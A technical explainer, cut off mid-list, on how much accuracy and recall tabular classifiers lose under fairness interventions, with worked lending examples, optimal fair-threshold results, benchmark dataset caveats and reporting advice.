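# What Debiasing Costs a Tabular Classifier in Accuracy and Recall, and How Studies Should Report It

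## Classifiers, fairness interventions and what accuracy and recall measure

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Lenders use classifiers to separate applicants who will probably repay from those who probably will not, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and employers use them to screen job applications. The data for these decisions is often a table with a row for each person and a column for each recorded fact, such as income, age or number of earlier convictions. A tabular classifier learns from a table of past cases that also includes the recorded outcome, such as whether the person repaid or was rearrested. This outcome is called the label, and the classifier predicts it for new people.

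Classifiers of this kind often produce different results for different demographic groups. A well-known example is COMPAS, which US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released court data from Broward County, Florida, and argued that COMPAS overstated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disagreed. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which presents an IBM toolkit for measuring and reducing such differences, describes the dispute as one about which measure of fairness is right.

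Since the late 2000s, computer scientists have built methods for reducing these differences. A fairness intervention, also called bias mitigation or debiasing, is any change to a classifier's data, training or outputs that serves this purpose. Researchers compare the altered classifier with a baseline model, which is the same classifier trained on the same data without the intervention. The altered classifier's decisions often match fewer of the recorded labels than the baseline's do. The apparent size of this loss depends heavily on the measure, and common measures can give conflicting results for the same decisions.

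### From a table row to a decision

Logistic regression, decision trees and random forests classify a row in two steps. They first give the row a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a positive label is more likely, and then compare the score with a threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write the rule as R > t, where R is the score and t is the threshold. Software usually sets t to 0.5 by default.

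Logistic regression computes the score from a weighted sum. Each column has one weight, the model multiplies each value in the row by its weight and adds the results to a constant, and a fixed S-shaped function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lender's model might have a constant of −1.0, a weight of 0.05 for each thousand dollars of income and a weight of −0.8 for each missed payment. For an applicant with an income of $40,000 and one missed payment, z = −1.0 + 2.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. This gives a score of 0.55, so the applicant gets a loan if the threshold is 0.5. Training finds the weights that make the recorded labels most probable, and the same weights apply to every applicant.

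A decision tree uses a sequence of yes/no tests rather than weights. Each row goes through tests such as whether income is above $30,000 or whether there are any missed payments, until it reaches an end point called a leaf. The score is the share of positive labels among the training rows in that leaf, which is how Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, obtain scores from their trees. If 40 past applicants reached a leaf and 26 of them repaid, everyone who reaches that leaf scores 0.65. To build the tree, the training algorithm finds the column and cut-off that best separate the two labels, splits the rows there, and repeats the search within each part. A tree with ten leaves can produce at most ten scores, so a small change in the threshold either changes nothing or flips the decision for everyone in a leaf.

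A random forest is a collection of such trees, often several hundred. The algorithm trains each tree on its own random sample of the rows and considers only a few randomly chosen columns at each split. The trees therefore differ, and many of their errors cancel when the forest averages their scores. Three trees that score an applicant at 0.65, 0.40 and 0.66 give a forest score of 0.57.

In all three models, the threshold is chosen separately from the score. Raising the threshold leads to fewer acceptances, and so fewer mistaken ones, but also to more refusals of people who would have repaid.

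### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose 1,000 people apply to this lender. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 240 are qualified, meaning that their recorded label is positive. Group B has 400 applicants, of whom 80 are qualified. The share of a group with a positive label is its base rate, here 40% for A and 20% for B. The baseline model makes these decisions:

| | Qualified, accepted (true positives, TP) | Qualified, refused (false negatives, FN) | Unqualified, accepted (false positives, FP) | Unqualified, refused (true negatives, TN) |
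|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Group B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 300 |
| Everyone | 220 | 100 | 80 | 600 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts.

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the labels: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 820 / 1,000 = 82.0%.
- Precision is the share of accepted people who are qualified: TP / (TP + FP) = 220 / 300 = 73.3%.
- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of qualified people whom the model accepts: TP / (TP + FN) = 220 / 320 = 68.75%. For group A it is 180 / 240 = 75%, and for group B 40 / 80 = 50%.

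Recall is calculated only from the qualified applicants. A lender that accepted all 1,000 applicants would have a recall of 100%, but its accuracy and precision would both be 32%. Recall alone is therefore no better a guide than accuracy alone.

The two are linked by an identity that Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, set out:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity

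Specificity is the share of unqualified people whom the model refuses, here 600 / 680 = 88.2%. With an overall base rate of 32%, the identity gives an accuracy of 0.32 × 0.6875 + 0.68 × 0.882 = 0.82. Recall's weight is the base rate, so it shrinks as positive labels become rarer. Here the weight is 0.32, so a ten-point fall in recall lowers accuracy by only 3.2 points if specificity doesn't change, and a modest gain in specificity can offset that loss entirely.

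Accuracy also gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) uses criminal sentencing to illustrate the problem: choosing a classifier for its accuracy there means treating a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

Recall also depends on which label counts as positive, and studies of the same data choose differently. For the COMPAS data, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats "no recidivism" as the favourable outcome, the decision a person wants. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) makes rearrest the positive class. Its logistic regression has a recall of 60.0% for Black defendants and 20.6% for white defendants. Here the higher recall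 is a disadvantage, because it means the model correctly flagged a far larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested than of the white defendants who were. In the lending example, the positive label is also the favourable outcome.

### When do two groups get equal treatment?

Ŷ = 1 denotes an acceptance, Y = 1 a positive label and G the group. A group's selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | G), is the share of its members who are accepted. The baseline model accepts 240 of 600 applicants in group A (40%) and 60 of 400 in group B (15%). Most studies use one or more of the following criteria. Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity.

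- Demographic parity means equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity means equal recall: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Equalized odds means equal recall and also equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the model accepts: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 1 and y = 0.

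The baseline model violates all of them. Its selection rates and recall each differ by 25 points between groups A and B, and its false positive rates are 16.7% in A (60 of 360) and 6.25% in B (20 of 320).

Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. Second, it rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. In the example, a classifier that made no mistakes would accept 40% of A and 20% of B, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. The second objection holds only if the labels are correct. If the observed labels are biased, a classifier that matches them perfectly reproduces that bias and still satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, because both condition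 on Y.

Groups with equal recall and equal false positive rates can still differ in precision if their base rates differ. Baygin and colleagues hold recall at 80% and specificity at 90% and lower the base rate from 50% to 0.1%, which reduces precision from 88.9% to 0.8%. If the lender gave both groups A's recall of 75% and A's false positive rate of 16.7%, precision would still be 75% in A but only about 53% in B, because B has more unqualified applicants for each qualified one.

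Studies also measure these criteria differently. They can report a gap in selection rates as a difference (25 points in the baseline) or a ratio (15 / 40 = 0.375). Some researchers connect the ratio with the "80% rule" in US legal practice, under which a value below 0.8 is a warning sign. For equalized odds, Le Quy and colleagues add the recall gap and the false positive gap, while Chen and colleagues average them. The baseline model scores 35.4 points by the sum and 17.7 by the average, so readers have to check which formula each study uses before comparing results.

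### Intervening in the data, the training or the outputs

Bellamy and colleagues group the interventions in their toolkit by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes the finished model's decisions. Most later comparisons use the same division.

Deleting the column that records sex or race, the most obvious change to the data, does little to reduce bias because other columns carry much of the same information. Postcode, for instance, can stand in for race. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect and use deletion as a weak baseline for their own methods.

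One of those methods is reweighing, which leaves every row and label as it is and gives each row a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of rows that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. For qualified applicants in B, the numerator is 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.128 and the actual share is 80 / 1,000 = 0.08, so the weight is 1.6. Qualified applicants in A get a weight of 0.6 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.8. Unqualified applicants get weights of 1.13 in A and 0.85 in B. After weighting, A's 240 qualified applicants count as 192 out of 600 and B's 80 count as 128 out of 400, so the base rate is 32% in both groups.

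In training, a row with weight 1.6 counts as 1.6 rows. Suppose a decision tree leaf holds ten qualified and ten unqualified applicants from B. Without weights, its score is 0.50, which does not exceed the threshold. With weights, its score is 16 / (16 + 8.5) = 0.65, and everyone in the leaf gets a loan. Logistic regression uses the weights in its loss, so an error on a qualified applicant from B counts twice as much as one on a qualified applicant from A. For learning methods that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate and drop rows to get the same effect.

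A blunter method in the same paper, massaging, changes labels. The number changed in each group is the gap in base rates times the product of the group sizes, divided by the total, which here is 0.2 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 48. Massaging would relabel 48 unqualified applicants in B as qualified and 48 qualified applicants in A as unqualified, starting with those whose scores are nearest the borderline. This too gives both groups a base rate of 32%. Neither method guarantees equal selection rates, because both equalise base rates only in the training data, and the model's predictions on new people are likely but not certain to follow.

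Interventions in training change what the algorithm optimises. The prejudice remover, one of the methods Chen and colleagues test, adds a penalty for discrimination to the quantity that training minimises. Adversarial debiasing trains a model to predict well while making it hard to recover a person's group from the predictions. The type of model determines which of these methods are available.

Output interventions change a classifier's decisions without changing the model. The most common uses a separate threshold for each group, say 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and the pair that loses the least accuracy can be found mathematically. Another, reject option classification, changes only the uncertain decisions near the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group. Bellamy and colleagues point out that such methods are easy to add to an existing classifier because it doesn't have to be retrained.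 However, group-specific thresholds require each person's group at the time of the decision. Kamiran and Calders allowed their methods to use the group during learning but not at prediction time.

### Two interventions with the same accuracy

The lender now wants to close the 25-point recall gap between A and B. Under Intervention 1 it accepts more people from B, and under Intervention 2 it accepts fewer from A.

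| | Baseline model | Intervention 1 (more of B) | Intervention 2 (fewer of A) | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives, A and B | 180 and 40 | 180 and 60 | 120 and 40 | 0 and 0 |
| False positives, A and B | 60 and 20 | 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 0 and 0 |
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| Recall, everyone | 68.75% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Recall, A and B | 75% and 50% | 75% and 75% | 50% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
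| Precision | 73.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% | undefined |
| Selection rate, A and B | 40% and 15% | 40% and 30% | 23.3% and 15% | 0% and 0% |

Both interventions achieve equal opportunity exactly and lower accuracy by two percentage points, so a study that reported only accuracy and the recall gap would make them look equivalent. Under Intervention 1, the lender accepts 60 more people from B, of whom 20 are qualified and 40 are not, so correct decisions fall by 20. Under Intervention 2, it rejects 100 people from A whom it used to accept, of whom 60 are qualified and 40 are not, so correct decisions also fall by 20. Intervention 2 closes the gap by making the better-off group do worse, which is called levelling down, and nobody in B benefits.

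Overall recall is 75% under Intervention 1 and 50% under Intervention 2. Precision is higher under Intervention 2, since a lender that refuses more people makes fewer bad loans. The fairness measures can also mislead, because which intervention leaves the smaller gap in selection rates depends on how the gap is measured. The difference is smaller under Intervention 2 (8.3 points against 10), but the ratio is closer to 1 under Intervention 1 (0.75 against 0.64).

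The two interventions, which tie in accuracy, also stop being equally good when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The baseline model makes 100 wrongful refusals and 80 wrongful acceptances, Intervention 1 makes 80 and 120, and Intervention 2 makes 160 and 40. Intervention 1 improves on the baseline if a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance. Intervention 2 improves on it only if a wrongful refusal is less than two-thirds as bad as a wrongful acceptance.

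### Accuracy when one class is rare

Refusing everyone gives the lender 68.0% accuracy with no gap between the groups on any criterion. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction trivially satisfies equalized odds. The accuracy of refusing everyone equals the share of people with the negative label, so it rises as positive labels become rarer. Baygin and colleagues calculate that a rule that never predicts the positive class is 99.0% accurate at a base rate of 1%.

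A useful classifier can easily have lower accuracy than a rule that finds no positive cases, which is known as the accuracy paradox. In another of their examples, 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, and the classifier finds 80 of them with 90 false positives. Its accuracy is 89.0%, while the rule that finds none has 90.0%. A common remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which is 85.0% for the classifier and 50.0% for the rule. For the lender, balanced accuracy is 78.5% under the baseline model, 78.7% under Intervention 1 and 72.1% under Intervention 2. The drop under Intervention 2 reflects levelling down that accuracy does not show.

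The paradox occurs in real data. Le Quy and colleagues ran logistic regression on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, with default as the positive class. The fitted model predicted that nobody would default. It was 78.2% accurate, and its gaps in selection rate and equalized odds were both zero, which puts it among the best in a ranking of datasets by fairness. Only its balanced accuracy of 50% and recall of zero reveal the failure. The same thing happened on their diabetes data, at 75.8% accuracy.

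An intervention that pushes a classifier towards giving the same answer for every case will therefore look fair, and the loss of accuracy may look small. A drop in accuracy is best compared with the gap in accuracy between the baseline model and the best constant answer. For the lender that gap is 14 points, so a drop of two points removes a seventh of it. On some of the standard datasets the gap is very small.

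### The benchmark datasets

Most of the experimental evidence on how much interventions lower accuracy and recall comes from a small set of public datasets. Chen and colleagues cite a count in which 90% of fairness papers use no more than three datasets. In the table below, the larger class's share of the data is also the accuracy of always predicting that class. The logistic regression figures are for models with no intervention. The figures for Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank and credit card default come from Le Quy and colleagues, those for MEPS from Chen and colleagues, and those for the ACS tasks from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021).

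| Dataset and what the model predicts | Rows | Larger class | Logistic regression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 (US, 1994) | 45,222 | 75.2% (no) | 78.6% |
| COMPAS: rearrest within two years (Florida, 2013–14) | 6,172 | 54.5% (no) | 64.1% |
| German Credit: good credit risk (1973–75) | 1,000 | 70.0% (yes) | 69.7% |
| Bank: client takes a term deposit (Portugal, 2008–13) | 45,211 | 88.3% (no) | 88.6% |
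| Credit card: default next month (Taiwan, 2005) | 30,000 | 77.9% (no) | 78.2% |
| MEPS: high use of medical care (US, 2015) | 15,830 | 82.8% (no) | – |
| ACSIncome: income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% |
| ACSPublicCoverage: public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% |
| ACSMobility: same address a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| ACSEmployment: in employment | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% |
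| ACSTravelTime: commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% |

In the datasets where most labels are negative, the base rate, or share of positive labels, is 24.8% for Adult, 45.5% for COMPAS, 11.7% for Bank and 17.2% for MEPS. Base rates also differ between groups within each dataset. In Adult, the label is positive for 31% of men and 11% of women. In German Credit, 72.3% of men and 64.8% of women count as good risks, and the gap by age is wider, at 72.8% of people over 25 and 57.9% of those 25 or younger.

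In the last two columns, logistic regression on German Credit does slightly worse than calling everyone a good risk, and on Bank and ACSMobility it beats the constant answer by at most a few tenths of a point. An intervention on ACSMobility could reduce the model to the constant answer and lower accuracy by only 0.1 points. ACSEmployment and ACSIncome, where the model beats the constant answer by 17.6 and 14.0 points, leave far more room for a loss to show. For the older tables, a difference of a few tenths is weak evidence, because Le Quy and colleagues used a single random split into training and test rows, and the class shares in the test rows differ a little from those of the whole table.

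Datasets with the same name can differ. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) collects 44 tabular datasets for fairness research and lists four versions each of Bank and German Credit and three of COMPAS, the largest of which has 11,757 rows. It lists Adult with 32,560 rows. Chen and colleagues use a Bank table of 30,488 rows with a base rate of 12.7%. Baseline models vary too. Using logistic regression on Adult, Le Quy and colleagues got 78.6% accuracy and Ding and colleagues got 85%. That difference between two unmodified models of the same type is three times the drop that either intervention caused at the lender.

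The datasets' age and quality are also problems. Simson and colleagues list contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes among the known defects of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and nearly 60% of their 44 datasets come from the United States. Researchers still use the old datasets. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset in its experiments, and *FairSplit* (2026), which proposes a new method for fair classification, uses Adult and COMPAS as its tabular datasets.

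Ding and colleagues traced the Adult data back to the Census Bureau's 1994 survey and found that the $50,000 cut-off sits at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Very few people in those two groups have a positive label, so a model can be accurate for them by nearly always predicting a low income. Ding and colleagues' logistic regression was 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, against 85% overall, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model favours them. Because the rebuilt data contain each person's actual income, Ding and colleagues could also move the cut-off and repeat the experiment with tree-based models. Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near $25,000, about the median income in 1994, than with one near $50,000. The people and the interventions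 were the same at both cut-offs, so a good part of the reason studies find small accuracy losses on Adult may be the choice of cut-off.

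## Mathematical results on when fairness must cost accuracy

How much accuracy a classifier must lose to meet a fairness criterion is partly a mathematical question. If the true probability of a positive label is known for every applicant, researchers can derive the most accurate classifier that meets the criterion, which they call the Bayes-optimal fair classifier, and compare it with the most accurate classifier overall. The difference in accuracy is the minimum loss for any model or intervention that meets the criterion using the same columns.

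### The most accurate classifier under demographic parity

Let q be the probability that an applicant's label is positive, given everything in the table, including the applicant's group. Accepting the applicant is correct with probability q and refusing is correct with probability 1 − q, so accepting instead of refusing adds q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 expected correct decisions. The most accurate rule therefore accepts exactly the applicants with q > 1/2, for whom this difference is positive.

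Demographic parity adds the constraint that groups A and B have equal selection rates. Let s_A and s_B be the groups' shares of all applicants (0.6 and 0.4 for the lender), and let D be the selection rate in A minus the selection rate in B. Accepting someone from A raises D in proportion to 1/s_A, and accepting someone from B lowers it in proportion to 1/s_B, because one person is a larger fraction of a smaller group.

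The standard way to handle such a constraint is to put a price on violating it. The price m is called a multiplier, and the rule now has to maximise accuracy − m × D. Each accepted applicant contributes

- 2q − 1 − m / s_A if they belong to A,
- 2q − 1 + m / s_B if they belong to B.

One applicant's contribution does not depend on anyone else's, so the best rule accepts everyone whose contribution is positive:

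accept from A if q > 1/2 + m / (2s_A)

accept from B if q > 1/2 − m / (2s_B)

As m rises from zero, the gap D shrinks, and the right m is the one at which D = 0. No other classifier with D = 0 can be more accurate, because the rule above maximizes accuracy − m × D, which equals accuracy when D = 0.

The thresholds move in opposite directions, and the smaller group's threshold moves further. When m = 0.15, the lender's thresholds are 0.625 for A and 0.3125 for B. To narrow the gap by one more percentage point, the lender can refuse 6 more people from A or accept 4 more from B. Refusing 6 people at A's threshold loses an average of 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25 correct decisions per person, or 1.5 in total. Accepting 4 people at B's threshold loses an average of 1 − 2 × 0.3125 = 0.375 per person, which is also 1.5 in total. If the two totals differed, the lender could make fewer errors by shifting some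 of the adjustment to the group with the smaller loss.

These thresholds are right for a lender whose columns are only moderately informative. Suppose the probabilities q are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 in group A and between 0 and 0.4 in group B, which keeps the base rates at 40% and 20%.

| | No constraint | Gap halved | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier m | 0 | 0.105 | 0.15 |
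| Threshold, A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.588 and 0.369 | 0.625 and 0.313 |
| Selection rate, A and B | 37.5% and 0% | 26.6% and 7.8% | 21.9% and 21.9% |
| Recall, A and B | 60.9% and 0% | 46.1% and 15.0% | 39.0% and 39.0% |
| Recall, everyone | 45.7% | 38.3% | 39.0% |
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 73.5% | 71.1% |

Halving the gap lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, and closing the other half lowers it by another 2.4. The second half lowers it more because the first people whose decisions change have probabilities near 1/2, where either decision is almost equally likely to be right, and later ones are clearer cases. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the trade-off frontier is convex for gaps measured as differences in selection rate, recall or false positive rate, so each further equal reduction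 in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last. A study that reports only full parity therefore shows the point on the curve with the largest loss of accuracy.

### Where the thresholds come from, and what happens when the group is unknown

Hardt and colleagues had already described the best classifier under exact equal opportunity. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) used a multiplier to also cover approximate fairness and the case where the classifier cannot see the group. The explicit formula with group sizes comes from *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022), which the same researchers' 2024 paper has largely replaced.

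When the group is hidden, q is the probability of a positive label given the other columns alone. Let r be the probability, given the same columns, that the applicant belongs to A. For demographic parity, Menon and Williamson's rule becomes

accept if q > 1/2 + k × (r − s_A)

where k is again a multiplier. Each applicant now has a personal threshold. With k = 0.3125, an applicant who is 80% likely to belong to A needs a probability above 0.56, and one who is 30% likely needs only 0.41. If the group is known, r is 1 or 0 and the rule gives 0.625 and 0.3125, the same two thresholds as before.

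Under the personal thresholds, a member of B whose postcode and income look typical of A faces a higher threshold than other members of B, although the aim was to help the group. The rule also can't be more accurate than the one that uses group membership, because a lender that knows an applicant's group can ignore it.

Menon and Williamson turned the formula into a method that fits one logistic regression to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combines the two scores. Changing k gives a different point on the frontier without retraining. On German Credit, with age over 25 as the group, their method was generally competitive with an in-training method and had lower balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) at high levels of fairness.

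The same paper explains why the loss is large on some datasets and negligible on others. Only people between the old and the new threshold get a different decision, and each changed decision lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2q − 1|. The loss is therefore small if few decisions change or if most of the people affected have probabilities near 1/2. It is zero if the columns that predict the label carry no information about the group, since the unconstrained classifier is then already fair.

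These results covered one two-valued characteristic. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends them to several characteristics. For instance, two sexes and four ethnic groups make eight subgroups, each with its own multiplier. An applicant's threshold then depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each subgroup. The paper also covers limits on the ratio of selection rates, as in the 80% rule.

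### What a perfect classifier loses

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier, but this doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost. The lender's perfect classifier gives loans to 40% of one group and 20% of the other, while parity requires the same rate for both. If a group's selection rate differs from its base rate, the error rate in that group is at least the difference between the two. For example, if 30% of a group with a 20% base rate get loans, at least 10% of the group are unqualified people with loans.

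With a common selection rate c, the overall error is therefore at least

0.6 × |c − 0.4| + 0.4 × |c − 0.2|

The accuracy loss is 12 points at c = 0.2, 10 points at c = 0.3, and 8 points at c = 0.4, which is the minimum. In general, the minimum loss is the smaller group's share times the gap in base rates, which in this example is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The lender reaches this minimum by accepting 80 unqualified people from B. Overall recall stays at 100% and precision falls to 80%.

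The solution that loses the least accuracy always adjusts the smaller group, whether or not that group is the disadvantaged one. If A had 400 applicants and B had 600, with the same base rates, the minimum loss would again be 8 points, but the lender would reach it by refusing 80 qualified people from A. Overall recall would fall from 100% to 71% and nobody in B would gain anything, so minimizing the accuracy loss can mean levelling down.

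Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower bound that applies to every classifier, perfect or not. Under demographic parity,

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ gap in base rates

The proof takes two steps. First, the distance between the base rates, 0.4 and 0.2, is at most the distance from 0.4 to c plus the distance from c to 0.2. Second, each of those distances is at most the error rate of the corresponding group. The two error rates therefore sum to at least the 20-point gap, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more, which is 10% for the lender. If the selection rates may differ by 5 points, the same steps give a minimum sum of 15 points.

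The bound weights the groups equally, whatever their size. If B made up 5% of applicants, a perfect classifier could lose as little as 1 point of overall accuracy, but 20% of the decisions about B would then be wrong. Zhao and Gordon note that overall error can be small even when a minority group's error is large. A small drop in overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an intervention did little harm, unless the study also reports error rates by group.

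The bound also applies to total error, not to the accuracy lost through an intervention. In the example with moderately informative columns, the unconstrained error rates are 28.75% in A and 20% in B, which sum to far more than 20 points. The bound is therefore satisfied before any intervention and cannot be used to tell whether parity will reduce accuracy. It is most useful for classifiers that are already very accurate. Parity lowers the perfect classifier's accuracy by 8 points and the moderate one's by 3.7, so better data can increase the accuracy lost to parity while also raising accuracy at every point on the frontier.

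### Why equal opportunity is different

A perfect classifier already satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, so neither criterion costs it any accuracy, whatever the base rates.

An imperfect classifier usually loses accuracy when it must have equal recall across groups. A threshold of 1/2 is the most accurate for each group, but recall at that threshold depends on the qualified people's probabilities, which can differ between groups. In the moderate example, the classifier accepts 60.9% of the qualified people in A and none in B, because nobody in B has a probability above 0.4. Equalizing recall requires changing the threshold for at least one group, and any such change lowers accuracy unless it changes nobody's decision.

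The best thresholds come from the same argument as before. The constraint now counts only qualified people, and an applicant with probability q counts as q of a qualified person. The price for accepting someone therefore grows with q, and Zeng and colleagues obtain these thresholds:

A: 1 / (2 − m / u_A)  B: 1 / (2 + m / u_B)

Here u_A and u_B are the shares of all applicants who are qualified members of A and of B, which are 0.24 and 0.08 for the lender. With m = 0.096, the thresholds are 0.625 in A and 0.3125 in B, and recall is 39.0% in both groups. The loss is 3.7 points, the same as for demographic parity. The two criteria give the same result here only because the probabilities in B are exactly half those in A. They normally lead to different thresholds and losses.

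Accuracy lost by enforcing equal opportunity is thus a sign that the columns identify qualified people less well in one group than in the other. Better columns can eliminate this loss, but they cannot eliminate the loss from enforcing demographic parity while the recorded base rates differ.

### What the theorems assume

The threshold results assume the true probabilities are known, but a trained model only estimates them. If the estimates are wrong, a cut-off of 1/2 on the model's score is no longer the most accurate rule, and an intervention can improve accuracy. Suppose some applicants from group B repay 60% of the time, but the model scores them at 0.45 because it learned mostly from group A. Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 then raises accuracy and narrows the gap in selection rates. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare the best fair classifier with the best classifier overall,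 because the baseline model in an experiment is rarely the best one possible.

The simple formulas assume that scores vary continuously, so that almost nobody sits exactly on a threshold. In a decision tree, everyone in a leaf shares a score, so there may be no thresholds that produce equal selection rates. In that case, according to a 2022 report by Zeng and colleagues, the optimal rule accepts people on the threshold at random, with a probability chosen to meet the fairness constraint. A lender that doesn't want to decide loans at random must accept either a remaining gap in selection rates or a larger loss of accuracy.

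Accuracy in all these results means agreement with the recorded labels. If those labels wrongly mark qualified people in B as unqualified, part of the 8-point loss comes from correcting those errors. If the true base rates are equal, the whole loss disappears when accuracy is measured against the true labels.

These results also assume a fixed set of columns. Adding information, such as rent payments for applicants who have no credit history, changes the probabilities q and therefore the whole frontier. A minimum loss calculated from one table applies only to that table, so a fairer and more accurate model may still be possible, but the lender would need different data to build it.

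### Estimating the frontier from limited data

In practice, researchers have to estimate the frontier from a sample, and the smaller group often has few rows. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025, revised October 2026) studies how much this adds to the loss. Its setting differs from the one above. Two groups share a single linear model, error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and unfairness is the gap between the groups' errors. The results therefore show how sampling error behaves when one model is used for two groups, but not how much accuracy is lost by requiring demographic parity.

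A planner puts weight w, between 0 and 1, on group A's error and 1 − w on group B's, and the target model is the one with the smallest weighted error. When the groups are balanced, meaning that each has a lower error than the other under its own best model, varying w traces the whole frontier. A model estimated from a sample has a weighted error at least as high as the target model's, and the size of the gap depends on what the planner knows.

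- If the planner already knows how the columns vary and correlate within each group, for example from a large set of applications without repayment records, the best method estimates each group's coefficients separately and combines them using that knowledge. Fallah and colleagues prove that no other method has a smaller worst-case loss. The loss does not grow when the two groups' true coefficients are further apart.
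- If the planner has to estimate those patterns from the same sample, there is an additional error that grows with the squared distance between the groups' coefficients. Ordinary weighted least squares is then the best possible method up to a constant factor.

This affects how much data to collect from each group. If the column patterns are known and both groups have equal noise and spread, a planner with w = 0.7 should draw about 70% of the sample from A. If the patterns are unknown and the groups are very different, the best split moves towards half and half, even if the planner cares more about one group. In one simulation, the theoretical best share for the first group was 73%, and the lowest error occurred at 71%.

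Sampling error also affects the groups unequally. Near the target model, a small change in the coefficients helps one group and harms the other, and these effects mostly cancel in the weighted total. The remaining effect on the total shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows, but the effect on each group shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. At n = 10,000, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.01. The overall error can therefore be very close to its planned level while one group's error is noticeably higher than planned. When the column patterns are known and equally spread in all directions, the probability that a given group has lower error than planned approaches one half in large samples.

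The paper also bounds the error along the entire frontier at once. With high probability, the distance between the planned and the achieved pair of group errors is, for every w, at most a constant times

√((d + log(8/δ)) / n_A) + √((d + log(8/δ)) / n_B)

plus smaller terms, where d is the number of columns, n_A and n_B are the sample sizes and δ sets the probability of failure. Halving this bound takes four times as many rows from both groups. If A has 10,000 rows and B has 400, B's term is five times as large as A's, and more data on A will hardly help. Because the bound holds for all weights together, a planner may look at the estimated curve before choosing a point on it. The constant depends on unknown features of the population, so the formula shows how fast the error falls but not how many rows a particular lender needs.

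Most of the paper's proofs concern linear regression. The paper also shows that, to a first approximation, logistic regression has the same two sources of error and the same uneven effect on groups. It has no such result for trees or forests.

### Estimating the best achievable curve

The most accurate fair classifier is also a useful benchmark, because knowing the best achievable accuracy at a given fairness gap lets an experimenter separate the loss that fairness requires from the loss that a particular algorithm adds. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, November 2026) gives a way to estimate the best accuracy at each gap. The method needs no feature columns or trained fair classifier, only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that the person's label is positive.

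Without a fairness constraint, the best decision about someone with soft label q is wrong with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. The average of these probabilities is the lowest possible error rate, which is 25.25% in the moderate example. Calculating the lowest error rate with the constraint takes four steps.

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to estimate the group shares (or, for equal opportunity, the shares of people who are qualified and in each group), and calculate the two thresholds for a given multiplier m.
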